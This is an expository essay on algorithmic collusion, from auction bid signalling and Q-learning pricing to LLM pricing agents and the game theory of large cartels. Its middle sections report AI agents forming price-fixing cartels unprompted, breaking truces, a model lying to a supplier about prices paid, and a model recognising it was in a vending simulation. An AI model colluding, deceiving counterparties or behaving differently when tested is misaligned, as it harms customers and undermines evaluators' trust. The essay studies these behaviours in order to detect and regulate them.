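Bidders may not need to talk to collude. When Germany auctioned ten blocks of radio spectrum in 1999, each new bid had to be at least 10% higher than the last (Klemperer, 2002). One company, Mannesmann, opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five blocks and 20 million on the other five. Because raising 18.18 million by 10% gives about 20 million, its rival, T-Mobil, took this as an offer to split the spectrum at that price. The auction ended after two rounds, with each company winning five blocks. Klemperer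 suggests ending rising auctions with a round of sealed bids so that the last two bidders cannot respond to each other, though the one who values the item less may then win.

Withholding names and losing bids would make it harder for a ring to check on its members, but also for honest bidders to check on the auctioneer. *Issues in Computational Vickrey Auctions* (Sandholm, 2000) includes lying auctioneers among the weaknesses of second-price rules. An auctioneer that receives bids of 20 and 5 could invent a third bid of 19 and charge the winner 19 instead of 5. Some sellers also have to verify and announce who won, so they cannot break up a ring by letting bidders use second names.

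A reserve price, below which the seller will not sell, limits how much a ring can take. With a reserve of 15, the ring in Sandholm's example pays 15 instead of 5. But if the most any bidder would pay in another auction is 14, the item stays unsold, even if the seller has no use for it.

VCG is known to be vulnerable to collusion, but it can still do better than another auction rule when bidders collude. Advertisers often leave their bidding for space on web pages to a marketing agency, and an agency that works for several competitors can coordinate their bids much as a ring centre would. *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2017) compared VCG, which Facebook used, with the rule that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo used, under which each winner pays roughly the next bid down. When an agency coordinated the bids, VCG did better on both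 revenue and efficiency.

The usual advice to prefer first-price auctions also assumes that bidders work out their best bid. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), Banchio and Skrzypacz found that programs learning to bid by trial and error colluded in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones.

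## Do AI agents form cartels without being told to?

Banchio and Skrzypacz studied auction programs that learned to collude by trial and error, without being told to. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had already found similar behavior among pricing programs in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). LLM agents have since reached cartel-like prices too, and researchers disagree about what can be concluded from such prices.

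### Sellers that learn by trial and error

In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, two sellers each pay 1 for a product and choose a new price every period. Customers differ slightly in which product they prefer, so a seller that charges a little less takes some of its rival's customers but not all of them. With 100 customers, a seller that charges p₁ while its rival charges p₂ sells

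100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units, where the 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing.

If both sellers charge about 1.47, neither can earn more in a single period by changing only its own price. This price is the Nash benchmark, and each seller earns about 22 per period. At the monopoly benchmark, a price of about 1.92, each earns about 34.

The sellers used Q-learning. Each kept a table with one entry for every combination of the last period's prices and the price it might charge now. The entry is an estimate of all the profit that would follow. After each period, the program corrects the entry it has just used:

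new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next period)

Here α is a small number that sets the speed of learning, and δ is the discount factor. At first the program often picks prices at random, then gradually switches to the price with the highest estimate. If a price cut today leads to low profits tomorrow, the last term lowers the estimate for the cut. Because the table includes the rival's last price, the program can learn to respond differently when the rival has just cut its price.

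The sellers learned to charge well above the Nash benchmark. When one cut its price, the other charged less for several periods, with the reduction shrinking a little each time. Nobody had programmed this response, and the sellers could communicate only through their prices.

Some economists doubted that this would happen outside a laboratory. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer point out in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that such programs need long and costly training and that a competitor can easily exploit them.

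### Sellers that run on a language model

A language model can set prices without further training, so Fish and colleagues put two agents running on a 2023 version of GPT-4 into the same market. Every period, each agent received up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The researchers did not give it the demand formula or tell it that its rival was a computer program.

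The researchers compared two prompts. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first added only that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The second mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more, and allowed risky or aggressive experiments. Neither mentioned cooperation or retaliation. The researchers ran each prompt 21 times, with 300 periods per run.

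Prices ended above the Nash benchmark with both prompts. With the first prompt, they were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the sellers' joint profit came close to the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues found the same pattern when they added random noise to demand, made the sellers unequal, or replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5.2. They also asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller into a cartel, and it answered that it would not. Honest sellers could each get that answer and still end up overcharging their customers. Companies including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

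The agents may have kept prices high to avoid price wars. Of the 88,419 sentences in their notes, 239 mentioned a price war, nearly all as something to avoid. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers went back to early periods of the 42 runs, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes, and let it set its price again. Over 3,024 repetitions, prices rose by an average of 0.039, compared with a monopolist's full markup of about 0.92. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by 0.038. The researchers erased the other notes in both tests, so the erasure alone cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

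### Dividing a market instead of fixing a price

Competitors can also divide products among themselves. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin and colleagues (2024) had LLM agents run firms and decide how much of several products to sell, a setting economists call Cournot competition. *Institutional AI* (2026), which repeated the experiment, reports that firms with a lasting memory in the original study came to specialise in different products without exchanging messages.

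An invented example shows what firms can gain by dividing a market. Two firms can make two products at no cost, and each product's price is 12 minus the total quantity on sale. If the firms compete in both, each sells 4 units of each product at a price of 4 and earns 32. If each makes only one product, it sells 6 units at a price of 6 and earns 36, and customers pay 50% more per unit. Either firm could still earn 9 more by secretly selling 3 units of the other's product, so both have an incentive to cheat, as members of a price cartel do. But firms may also specialise because each is better at making one product, and the resulting division of the market looks much the same as a collusive one.

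### What does a high price prove?

Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" broadly, for any outcome above the competitive level if learning programs reach it without human design. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) use a narrower definition, under which a high price is collusive only if undercutting it would provoke a response that makes undercutting unprofitable.

One of their own tests shows why the definition matters. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, was bad at setting prices. It charged an average of about 7.4 for a product that cost it 1, ignored its rival, and earned only 13% of what it would have earned at the Nash benchmark. Judged by price alone, it would look like the most successful cartel in the study.

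Fish and colleagues had also looked for punishment. When a rival's previous price was 1.00 lower, an agent's price tended to be 0.10 lower with the first prompt and 0.02 lower with the second. Tran and Yu object that prices also move together when nobody is punishing. In this market, a seller that cares only about today's profit should cut its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for every 1.00 its rival cuts, because its own best price has fallen. They then told the model gpt-oss-20b that only the current period counted, which left it no reason to punish, and found the same kind of correlation, at 0.21.

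The test with the implanted sentences is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the notes themselves. It shows that an agent charges more when its notes mention a price war, but it does not show that the rival would actually start one.

### Clone the market and force a price cut

Tran and Yu test how a rival would respond to a price cut by copying a running market, including each agent's history and notes. They force one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, then let both markets continue. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the forced price is 1.63. If the rival's next price is 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original, the rival has matched the full cut, which counts as a response of 1.

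Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies of a market might diverge by chance. The researchers therefore gave both copies the same random numbers. When they copied a market and changed nothing, models run on the researchers' own servers gave the same answer in 94–98% of cases. OpenAI's models, which they could reach only through the company's interface, did so in 23–45% of cases. This makes the OpenAI results noisier but does not bias them.

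Tran and Yu count a seller's response to a rival's price cut as enforcement if the response is larger than that of a seller interested only in today's profit, and if the cut is unprofitable. They also multiply all prices and costs by ten. Sellers that understand their market should then charge ten times as much, while a seller that follows a fixed habit may not.

The test found punishment where Tran and Yu expected it. Q-learners responded to a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the seller that cut first lost money, which supports Calvano and colleagues' 2020 finding. The test also detected punishment by another model, Qwen3-8B, when Tran and Yu instructed it to punish.

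But Q-learners do not always need punishment to behave like a cartel. Tran and Yu also had them trade an asset whose value only they could observe, in a market where a cartel gains by trading less. The Q-learners went 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, but when one was forced to trade more, it earned more and the other never reacted. Q-learners that ignored future profits traded even less than a cartel would. Large orders sometimes lose money through bad luck, so the programs stop placing them and never learn that they are profitable on average.

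### What a small model learned from its rivals

Tran and Yu also trained Qwen3-0.6B with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earned more than others. What the model learned depended on the seller it trained against.

In self-play, where it trained against copies of itself, it learned to add half a unit to its cost and charge 1.50, close to the Nash benchmark. It did not respond to its rival. When the researchers multiplied the currency by ten, it still added only half a unit, charging 10.50 on a cost of 10, although the Nash benchmark was now 14.73.

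Next, they trained it against a rival that always copied its last price. Cutting the price never raised profit for long against this rival, so the model learned to keep it high. When two copies of the trained model competed, both charged 2.00 and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. This resembles a cartel without enforcement, because neither copy responded when the other cut its price by 10%. Either could have taken customers from the other at no risk, but both had learned in training to expect a rival to match any cut.

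Real enforcement appeared only after the model was trained against a rival that undercut the monopoly price by 10–25% about half the time. The model learned to match these cuts, and two copies of it again charged 2.00. This time, when one copy cut its price by 10%, the other matched the cut in full, and the cut lost money. Prices and profits were almost the same as for the pair that never retaliated. Because both sellers charged a steady 2.00, their past prices had no variation for a statistical comparison to analyze.

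| Sellers | Typical price | Response, as a multiple of the cut | Did the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 1.80 | 1.3 | No |
| Small LLM, self-play | 1.50 | 0 | No clear effect |
| Small LLM, trained against a copying rival | 2.00 | 0 | Yes |
| Small LLM, trained against a cheat (one of four such runs) | 2.00 | 1.0 | No |
| GPT-5.2, prompted only | 2.03 on average | 1.0 | No clear effect |

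The enforcement was unreliable, though. Tran and Yu repeated the training against the cheat nine times, and the copies enforced a high price in four runs, two of them narrowly. In three others, the price was high, but cutting it by 10% was profitable. In the last two, the copies undercut each other in a price war. With so few runs, the true rate of enforcement could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

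It was also weak when it did occur. The demand formula shows why. Suppose both sellers charge 2.00 and earn 33.3 each, one cuts its price for a single period, and the other matches the cut in the next period, when the first has already gone back to 2.00. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first seller's gains and losses are:

| Size of the cut | Gain in the first period | Loss in the second | Balance |
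|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.1 | 4.7 | +0.7 |
| 10% | 8.8 | 9.7 | −0.4 |
| 20% | 9.4 | 19.0 | −8.6 |

A seller can therefore cut its price by 5% and profit even if its rival matches every cut. Tran and Yu found the same in their simulations, where cuts of up to 5% were profitable, cuts of 10% were close to break-even, and cuts of 20% were unprofitable.

A full price war would have deterred the cheat and earned the model more, but the model never learned to start one. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model already gives sometimes, and this model tried a price war between 5 and 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating. When the researchers replaced one response in ten with a price war, the model learned to start price wars, but in three of four runs it did so only in situations like those where the researchers had forced one. Q-learners, which try every price,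 discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but needed 30 times as much experience.

The result with the cheat is probably the most worrying for companies. The model learned to cope with a rival that kept undercutting it, which is a reasonable thing to want from a pricing agent. When paired with a copy of itself, it began enforcing a cartel, though nobody had trained it to do so. Two competitors that bought the same pricing agent could create such a pair without knowing it.

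### Models that nobody trained to set prices

Most companies would prompt an existing model instead of training their own. Tran and Yu tested nine such models in the pricing market and found that only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, while a seller maximizing only current profit would have matched about 37% of it. When they told GPT-5.2 that only the current period counted, it stopped responding this way.

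Punishing did not reliably lead to a cartel. Of eight sessions with GPT-5.2, two reached cartel-like prices, one settled above the monopoly price, one was lopsided, two ended low, and in two the price was still falling after 100 periods. Average profit was 1.14 times the competitive level, a difference that could be due to chance. Fish and colleagues report that their results hold with GPT-5.2. The two studies may largely agree about prices, since Tran and Yu also found high average prices, but they disagree more about what causes them.

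Several of the other models seemed to anchor on the currency, and their position between the two benchmarks moved when the researchers multiplied everything by ten. Their written reasoning was also a poor guide to their behavior. Some open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their answers, but none retaliated.

These results do not rule out collusion among LLM agents in general. The trained models were small by current standards, with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and faced only one rival at a time. Tran and Yu tested only one commercial model, GPT-5.2, at high reasoning effort in the pricing market, and stronger models have since replaced it. They did not test GPT-4, so nobody has shown whether the agents in the original experiment by Fish and colleagues would have punished a price cut. A one-period cut also may not provoke a seller that punishes only repeated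 cheating.

### High prices without any threat

Customers may be no better off even if no seller would punish a price cut. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved that prices can stay high between two sellers even when both try to maximise their own revenue and neither's program contains threats.

An invented case gives the idea. Sellers A and B have no costs, all customers buy from the cheaper one, and nobody will pay more than 10. B draws its price each day at random, evenly from 0 to 10, and never looks at what A charges. A program that charges p makes a sale whenever B's price is higher, so A can expect to earn

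p × (1 − p/10)

per customer. This is highest at p = 5, where A earns 2.50. If A's program learns from experience, it will settle at about 5. Customers then pay 5 on half of all days and 2.50 on average on the others, or 3.75 overall. If the two sellers undercut each other all the way, customers would pay nothing.

B could earn more for a while by charging just under 5, but A's program would then learn to charge less, and B would lose the gain. B is better off staying unpredictable and giving A no reason to cut its price.

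In the general result, prices stay above the competitive level if seller A uses any no-regret algorithm and seller B uses any pricing policy that earns it at least as much as random pricing. A no-regret algorithm earns about as much in the long run as the best single price would have. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also found a pair of programs, neither with explicit threats, that keeps prices near the monopoly level, and neither seller would gain by switching programs.

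If Tran and Yu tested the invented pair, they would find no enforcement, because B ignores A's price. Yet A can't profit by cutting its price, so competition won't correct the market. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to be wider, the opposite of what Tran and Yu recommend. The wider definition is more useful for finding out how much customers are losing, but it is too wide for deciding what to change in the agents, because it covers both a badly calibrated model and a working cartel.

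### Agents that agree openly

The sellers in all these markets could communicate only through their actions. When agents can send messages, many propose a cartel. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes auctions with three buyers and three sellers, all LLM agents, over eight rounds. Each agent was told to maximise its profit and could send private messages. The prompts did not suggest any use for the messages.

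Sellers soon used them to propose minimum prices and take turns winning. One agent running on Grok 4 suggested, "Let's rotate who gets the high bid". An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 told the other sellers that they had pushed the price from 66 to 83 and should now hold it at 85. Another model, OpenAI's o3, read the records and scored each game from 0 to 10 for illegality. Across 13 models, all now out of date, the share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19% for an early version of Grok 3 to 75% for Grok 4.

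The scores are less reliable than the messages. They depend on the judgement of a single model, which was also one of the 13 tested, and they do not measure how much the buyers overpaid. In some high-scoring games, a seller and a buyer agree on a price, for instance by both naming 70. That may break the rules of a sealed auction and shut out other sellers, but in most markets it would be an ordinary sale. The prompts also told each agent that it only carried out trades and that another system handled risk checks, which may have encouraged it to leave legal questions to that system.

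Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has reported open cartels in a longer simulation. In its Vending-Bench Arena, models run competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year and try to make as much money as they can. Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel there in early 2026, as Futurism reported. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found fewer cartels with that model, released in May. The problem then returned with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model was the only one of three competitors to propose fixing prices in the arena, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

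The models sometimes broke the price agreements they made. In a game reported in July, three models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 to sell for no less than $2.15, then immediately charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch story that Reece (2026) quotes. Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point Opus 5 noted that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but it later moved towards fixing them anyway.

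These agents had an agreement but little enforcement, while the copies of Qwen3-0.6B that had trained against a cheat had some enforcement but no agreement. Researchers who looked only at messages would find the agreement but miss the Qwen copies' enforcement.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports that none of these three newer models colluded in four arena games. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, while its successor Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. All three newer models still deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5, for example, multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that it had paid the lower amounts.

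A model that refuses to collude in a test may also have recognised the test. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 新智元, Andon Labs later reported that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was in a vending simulation and remembered the research paper describing how demand worked there. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and was partly right, because the simulation includes suppliers that cheat or go out of business. This doesn't show that Opus 5.5 was pretending, but it makes thirty refusals in a simulation weaker evidence about real markets than they seem.

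### What to do about each

AI agents sometimes form cartels without being told to, if a cartel means an open agreement. They often charge high prices without such an agreement. There is less evidence that they keep prices high by punishing price cuts, and for LLM agents it comes mostly from small models and a few sessions with GPT-5.2. A measure that deals with one of these behaviors may do nothing about the others, so it matters which one an investigator has found.

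Better software may be enough to fix high prices that nobody enforces. Tran and Yu's asset traders, for example, stopped avoiding large orders after a change to the way they learned. The owner of the model that charged 7.4 would presumably want to fix it, since it earned far less than it would have at the competitive price. Owners have less reason to fix flaws that raise their profits, so a regulator might have to require tests before a company uses such an agent. Rules about prompts would be difficult to write, because the two prompts that Fish and colleagues compared both look harmless. A ban on threats would not cover programs like those of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, so a regulator would have to look at the prices themselves or at how the programs choose them.

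Open agreement leaves messages that investigators can read if someone keeps them. Companies can limit what their agents send to competitors, and developers can train models to refuse such agreements, as Opus 5.5 did. Existing law is also more useful against open agreement. Under the Sherman Act, companies that agree to fix prices commit an offence even if one of them cheats immediately, so human sellers who did what the vending agents did could not use the $2.14 price as a defence. It is less clear when a court would treat an agent's message as its owner's agreement.

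If sellers keep prices high by retaliating against price cuts, deleting their messages or chat channel changes nothing. A regulator would have to make retaliation slower or less certain, for example by delaying when sellers see each other's prices. The delay might need to be long. In the simple two-seller cartel of the previous section, with the discount factor of 0.95 that Tran and Yu use, sellers could sustain the monopoly price if they noticed a cut 13 periods late, but not 14. Customers who compare prices would still need to see them during the delay, and it is hard to show a price to every customer while hiding it from a competitor's agent.

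Before choosing a remedy, an investigator needs to know whether the other agents would punish one that cut its price. The most direct test is to copy the market and force one agent to cut its price. This requires a copy of each agent, its notes and its history, which normally only the companies have. Where an agent cannot be copied, Tran and Yu suggest testing it in a replica of its market or comparing price cuts across similar markets, though these methods are less precise. Companies may come under pressure to run such tests themselves. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, who said in 2026 that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works.

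## Does a cartel survive when the agents are very many?

A cartel of two sellers holds if the discount factor is at least 1/2. With n sellers of the same product, each gets only π/n of the monopoly profit π, but a seller that undercuts the rest by a cent still takes almost all of π that day. If the others respond by charging the competitive price for good, staying in the cartel pays at least as well as cheating when

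(π/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Ten sellers therefore need a discount factor of at least 0.9, and 1,000 sellers need 0.999.

Agents can sustain a cartel with many sellers by repricing quickly, because a seller loses very little by waiting for one short period. If sellers reprice daily and interest is 5% a year, a day's wait costs about 0.0137%, and the condition allows about 7,300 sellers. At that rate, a permanent income is worth 20 years of payments, so staying in the cartel is worth 7,300 daily shares of its profit. A cheat in a cartel of n sellers collects n daily shares at once, so cheating pays only if n is greater than 7,300. With hourly repricing, the limit is about 175,000.

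All this assumes that the others notice a price cut immediately. If they take L days, the condition becomes δᴸ ≥ 1 − 1/n. The longest delay that meets this condition is 14 years for two sellers, about two years for ten, and about a week for 1,000.

The formula also assumes that a seller who cheats can serve every customer. That may be true of a company that sells software, but not of a delivery company with three vans. If no seller can handle more than twice its usual sales, cheating at most doubles a day's profit, and a discount factor of 1/2 is enough to sustain the cartel with any number of sellers.

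### What the members can see

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, model two sellers that detect a rival's price cut only some of the time. The less likely they are to detect it, the more patient they have to be. For n sellers of the same product, the same reasoning gives

n ≤ 1 + ρ × δ / (1 − δ),

where ρ is the probability that the others detect a cut. If they detect one cut in ten, the limit with daily repricing falls from 7,300 sellers to about 730.

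Large groups also have more false alarms. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, start with an alarm that sounds whenever at least one member defects. If nobody defects by accident, this alarm can sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because each member knows that its own defection would set it off. Now suppose each member defects by accident 1% of the time. With 10 members, the alarm stays silent in about 90% of rounds, with 100 members in 37%, and with 1,000 members in 0.004%. In the largest group, the alarm sounds in almost every round anyway, so one more defection barely changes the chance that it sounds.

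Sugaya and Wolitzky measure how much a signal can reveal about what all the members did, using a quantity from information theory called channel capacity. If C is the channel capacity and N the number of members, they prove that cooperation is impossible when

(1 − δ) × N / C

is very large. Members then act almost as if only the current round mattered. A group that doubles in size needs about twice as much information, or members that discount the future half as much. The proof requires some random error in what each member does, independent of the others' errors.

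The market price is a single number, so C stays roughly constant however many sellers there are. A cartel that watches only this price needs more patience as it grows. On a website that lists every seller's price separately, C grows with the number of sellers, and a large cartel can have as much information per member as a small one. Agents could read thousands of these listings every minute, though they would miss private discounts.

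A company that collects data from many competitors could also supply this information. Keppo and colleagues note that the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted this kind of information sharing.

### Price wars and fines

A cartel can punish cheating with a price war, which hurts every member, or with a penalty for the cheater alone. Either may work in a small cartel. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that in a large one, collective punishment such as a price war is useless unless members are extremely patient, and the patience they need grows roughly exponentially with the size of the group.

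Suppose 1,000 sellers get a weekly report that correctly flags 90% of members that cheat by cutting their prices and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. If nobody cheats, the report flags about 100 members on average. The sellers agree to start a price war whenever it flags at least 120. This happens in 2.2% of weeks when nobody cheats, and in only 2.7% when one seller does. To deter cheating, a war therefore has to cost each seller about 220 times what that seller could gain by cheating for a week. Even if nobody cheats, accidental wars then cost each seller an average of nearly five times that gain per week.

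The sellers could wait for more apparent cheats before starting a war. This would lower the average loss, but also the chance that any one cheat will cause a war. To bring the average loss below the gain from cheating, they would have to wait for about 213 apparent cheats, which honest sellers would reach by chance about once in 2 × 10²⁵ weeks. To deter cheating, a war would then have to cost more than 10²⁵ times the gain from cheating, which is more than any company has to lose.

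A fine for each member that appears to have cheated works much better. The fine needs to be only 1.25 times the gain from cheating, because cheating raises the chance of paying it from 10% to 90%. An honest member pays an average of an eighth of that gain each week, whether the cartel has ten members or ten thousand. The cartel can also audit members at random instead of getting a report on everyone, but if it audits only 1% of them each week, the fine has to be 100 times larger.

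Sugaya and Wolitzky point to a real cartel of this size, the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, whose more than 7,000 members make over 90% of Canada's maple syrup. The federation monitors their sales, and members that break its rules can face searches, fines, impounded syrup and eventually the loss of their farms. But the government approves of this cartel. A secret cartel of pricing agents could not seize property, and if its members all sell in one open market, they cannot cut prices to punish a cheat without also hurting each other.

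Even fines may not be enough to hold a price cartel together. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that a large group can cooperate if it observes its members well enough, but only if the gain from cheating does not grow with the group. They note that price competition may not meet this second condition. If each new seller brings new customers to the market, a seller that undercuts everyone gains more in a larger cartel.

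### Members that always compete

The theory so far assumes that every member wants the cartel to succeed and understands how it works. Sugaya and Wolitzky drop this assumption in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (2020). Some of their players always make the same choice, such as competing, whatever the others do. The players are also anonymous, so each one's profit depends on its own choice and on how many others make each choice, but not on which others make it.

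Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 10% chance of being one that always competes, so that there are about 100 of them but nobody knows the exact number. If one of the other agents imitates them, the group behaves as if it had 101. There could easily have been 101 by chance, so the others cannot respond strongly to the imitator without also responding strongly to chance. Imitation therefore cannot be much less profitable than cooperation. But in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, a player that defects always earns more than one that cooperates in the same round. Both can be true only if nearly everyone defects nearly all the time.

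The result holds for every discount factor, so making the agents more patient does not help. It also does not require many bad apples. If the group has one bad apple on average, an agent who imitates one can change the probability of any outcome by at most about 37 percentage points, and if it has 100 on average, by at most about 4. The argument fails if everyone knows exactly how many bad apples there are, because one more would then be noticeable.

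The same thing can happen to companies that choose how much to produce. In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, some companies always produce the competitive amount, perhaps because they do not know the others are trying to collude. As the number of companies grows, the industry's total profit falls to zero, however patient the other companies are. A pricing agent that ignores its rivals could have a similar effect on a cartel without anyone intending it.

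A large group can fail to cooperate even when it knows who did what. In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022), the group can reward or punish individual members, but cooperation still fails if those who never cooperate can be sure of earning more than the average member. For example, a large group cannot fund a public good through voluntary contributions even if it rewards contributors, but it can if it is able to penalise those who do not contribute, as the maple syrup federation does.

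### From two sellers to five

No published experiment appears to have tested a price cartel of thousands of agents. The pricing experiments with LLM agents have used at most eight sellers, so applying their results to thousands is extrapolation.

Even with so few sellers, experiments can show whether adding one makes a difference. It did in laboratory experiments with people by Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004). *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites them as confirmation that collusion is harder with more firms. Members of a larger group are more tempted to cheat and also find it harder to agree on a price, and an experiment that changes only the number of firms cannot separate the two effects.

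Keppo and colleagues tested groups of two to five LLM agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues used for Q-learners. All agents ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters. Their prompts gave them a discount factor of 0.95, and they could see up to 100 periods of past prices but not the demand formula. The researchers ran each group size 10 times. A run ended once all prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

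Prices rose to 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, but only 11% with four and 3% with five. These percentages all use the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47. More sellers compete harder, so the competitive price itself falls as the group grows. The last two columns use the demand formula to correct for this:

| Sellers | Final price | Rise above 1.47 | Competitive price for this group | Rise above that price |
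|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price for their group, which is also 2.00. With five sellers, prices never settled, so Keppo and colleagues reported the lowest price in the final period. The average must have been at least as high, so customers of the five paid at least 15% more than under full competition. Collusion weakened with more than three sellers, but the 3% figure overstates how much.

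The groups of two and three took about 200 periods to settle, and the groups of four took 542. Part of this delay may come from the definition of settling, because five prices that vary at random are less likely than two to stay within 5% of each other. In their explanations, agents in groups of three wrote about matching the others at 2.00, and agents in groups of five wrote about the danger of a price war. Keppo and colleagues did not force a price cut to test whether the other agents would punish it.

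### Sellers that differ

A market with thousands of sellers would probably include agents with different goals, data and software. Keppo and colleagues tested several such differences in a market with two sellers, where the competitive price is 1.47. When one seller cared about the future and the other only about the current period, prices ended 10% above the competitive level, compared with 22% when both cared about the future. When only one seller could see its rival's past prices, prices ended 7% above the competitive level. The seller without this information settled at about 1.60, and the other undercut it at 1.55.

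An LLM agent paired with a Q-learner never reached a stable high price. The LLM agent repeatedly held its price up to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learner kept changing its own. But two LLM agents of different sizes, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion, still ended with prices 21% above the competitive level, though they took more than twice as long to get there. The smaller model gradually learned to follow the larger one.

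Keppo and colleagues repeated some of these tests with GPT-5-mini. Two patient sellers charged 2.31, above the monopoly price of 1.92, and mixed pairs charged less. When the prompt told two patient sellers to avoid collusion, they charged 1.04 for a product that cost them 1.00. This is far below the price at which each would have earned the most by competing, so their owners would have had good reason to remove the instruction.

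Lee tested markets of four sellers that ran on models from different companies, all of them small and cheap: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Some markets had four copies of one model, some had two copies each of two models, and some had one of each. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods. In this market the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. The last column shows how much of the extra profit available from collusion the sellers captured, from 0% at the competitive level to 100% at the monopoly level:

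| The four sellers | Average price | Extra profit captured |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers earned profits below the competitive level because their prices usually drifted so high that customers stopped buying. The choice of model mattered at least as much in these markets as going from three sellers to four did in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues.

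Mixing models did not reduce collusion by itself. On average, mixed markets captured 31% of the extra profit and single-model markets captured 40%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, markets with one of each model colluded significantly less than the average single-model market, and half of their runs ended near the competitive level. The results for individual pairs are weaker evidence because none remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

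Lee attributes the pattern to each model's opening price and to when it stops changing its price. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Both lowered their prices for about 30 periods, then mostly kept them steady. After that, a Gemini or Claude seller that had just been undercut lowered its own price in the next period only about one time in five. With so little retaliation, a seller could profit by pricing slightly below the leader. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79, and the DeepSeek sellers earned more. An investigator who looked only for the most profitable seller would therefore miss the one that had kept prices up.

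There is also some evidence from real markets that one different seller can matter. Lee cites a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, in which profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

### A thousand copies of one agent

In the condition δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, n is the number of sellers that make separate choices. Suppose 1,000 sellers run the same model with the same instructions and always reach the same decision. None of them can undercut the others, because when one cuts its price they all do. They can only all charge 7 euros or all charge 5, and 7 is more profitable. By this argument, a market with 1,000 sellers and three models is closer to a market with three sellers than to one with 1,000 sellers that choose separately.

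Anthropic's study of August 2026 shows that copies of the same model can make very similar choices. When 30 agents running on the same model started a programming project at the same moment, 18 gave their first code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents free to build anything impressive mostly chose one of two kinds of program. Among Lee's sellers, every copy of Gemini also opened at the same price without exchanging a message.

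Anthropic's agents agreed on their price floors in games with three to eight sellers, who all had the same costs and shared a private channel. Without a direct channel, the sellers matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching alone would be weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with equal costs who competed prices down to cost would also charge the same price.

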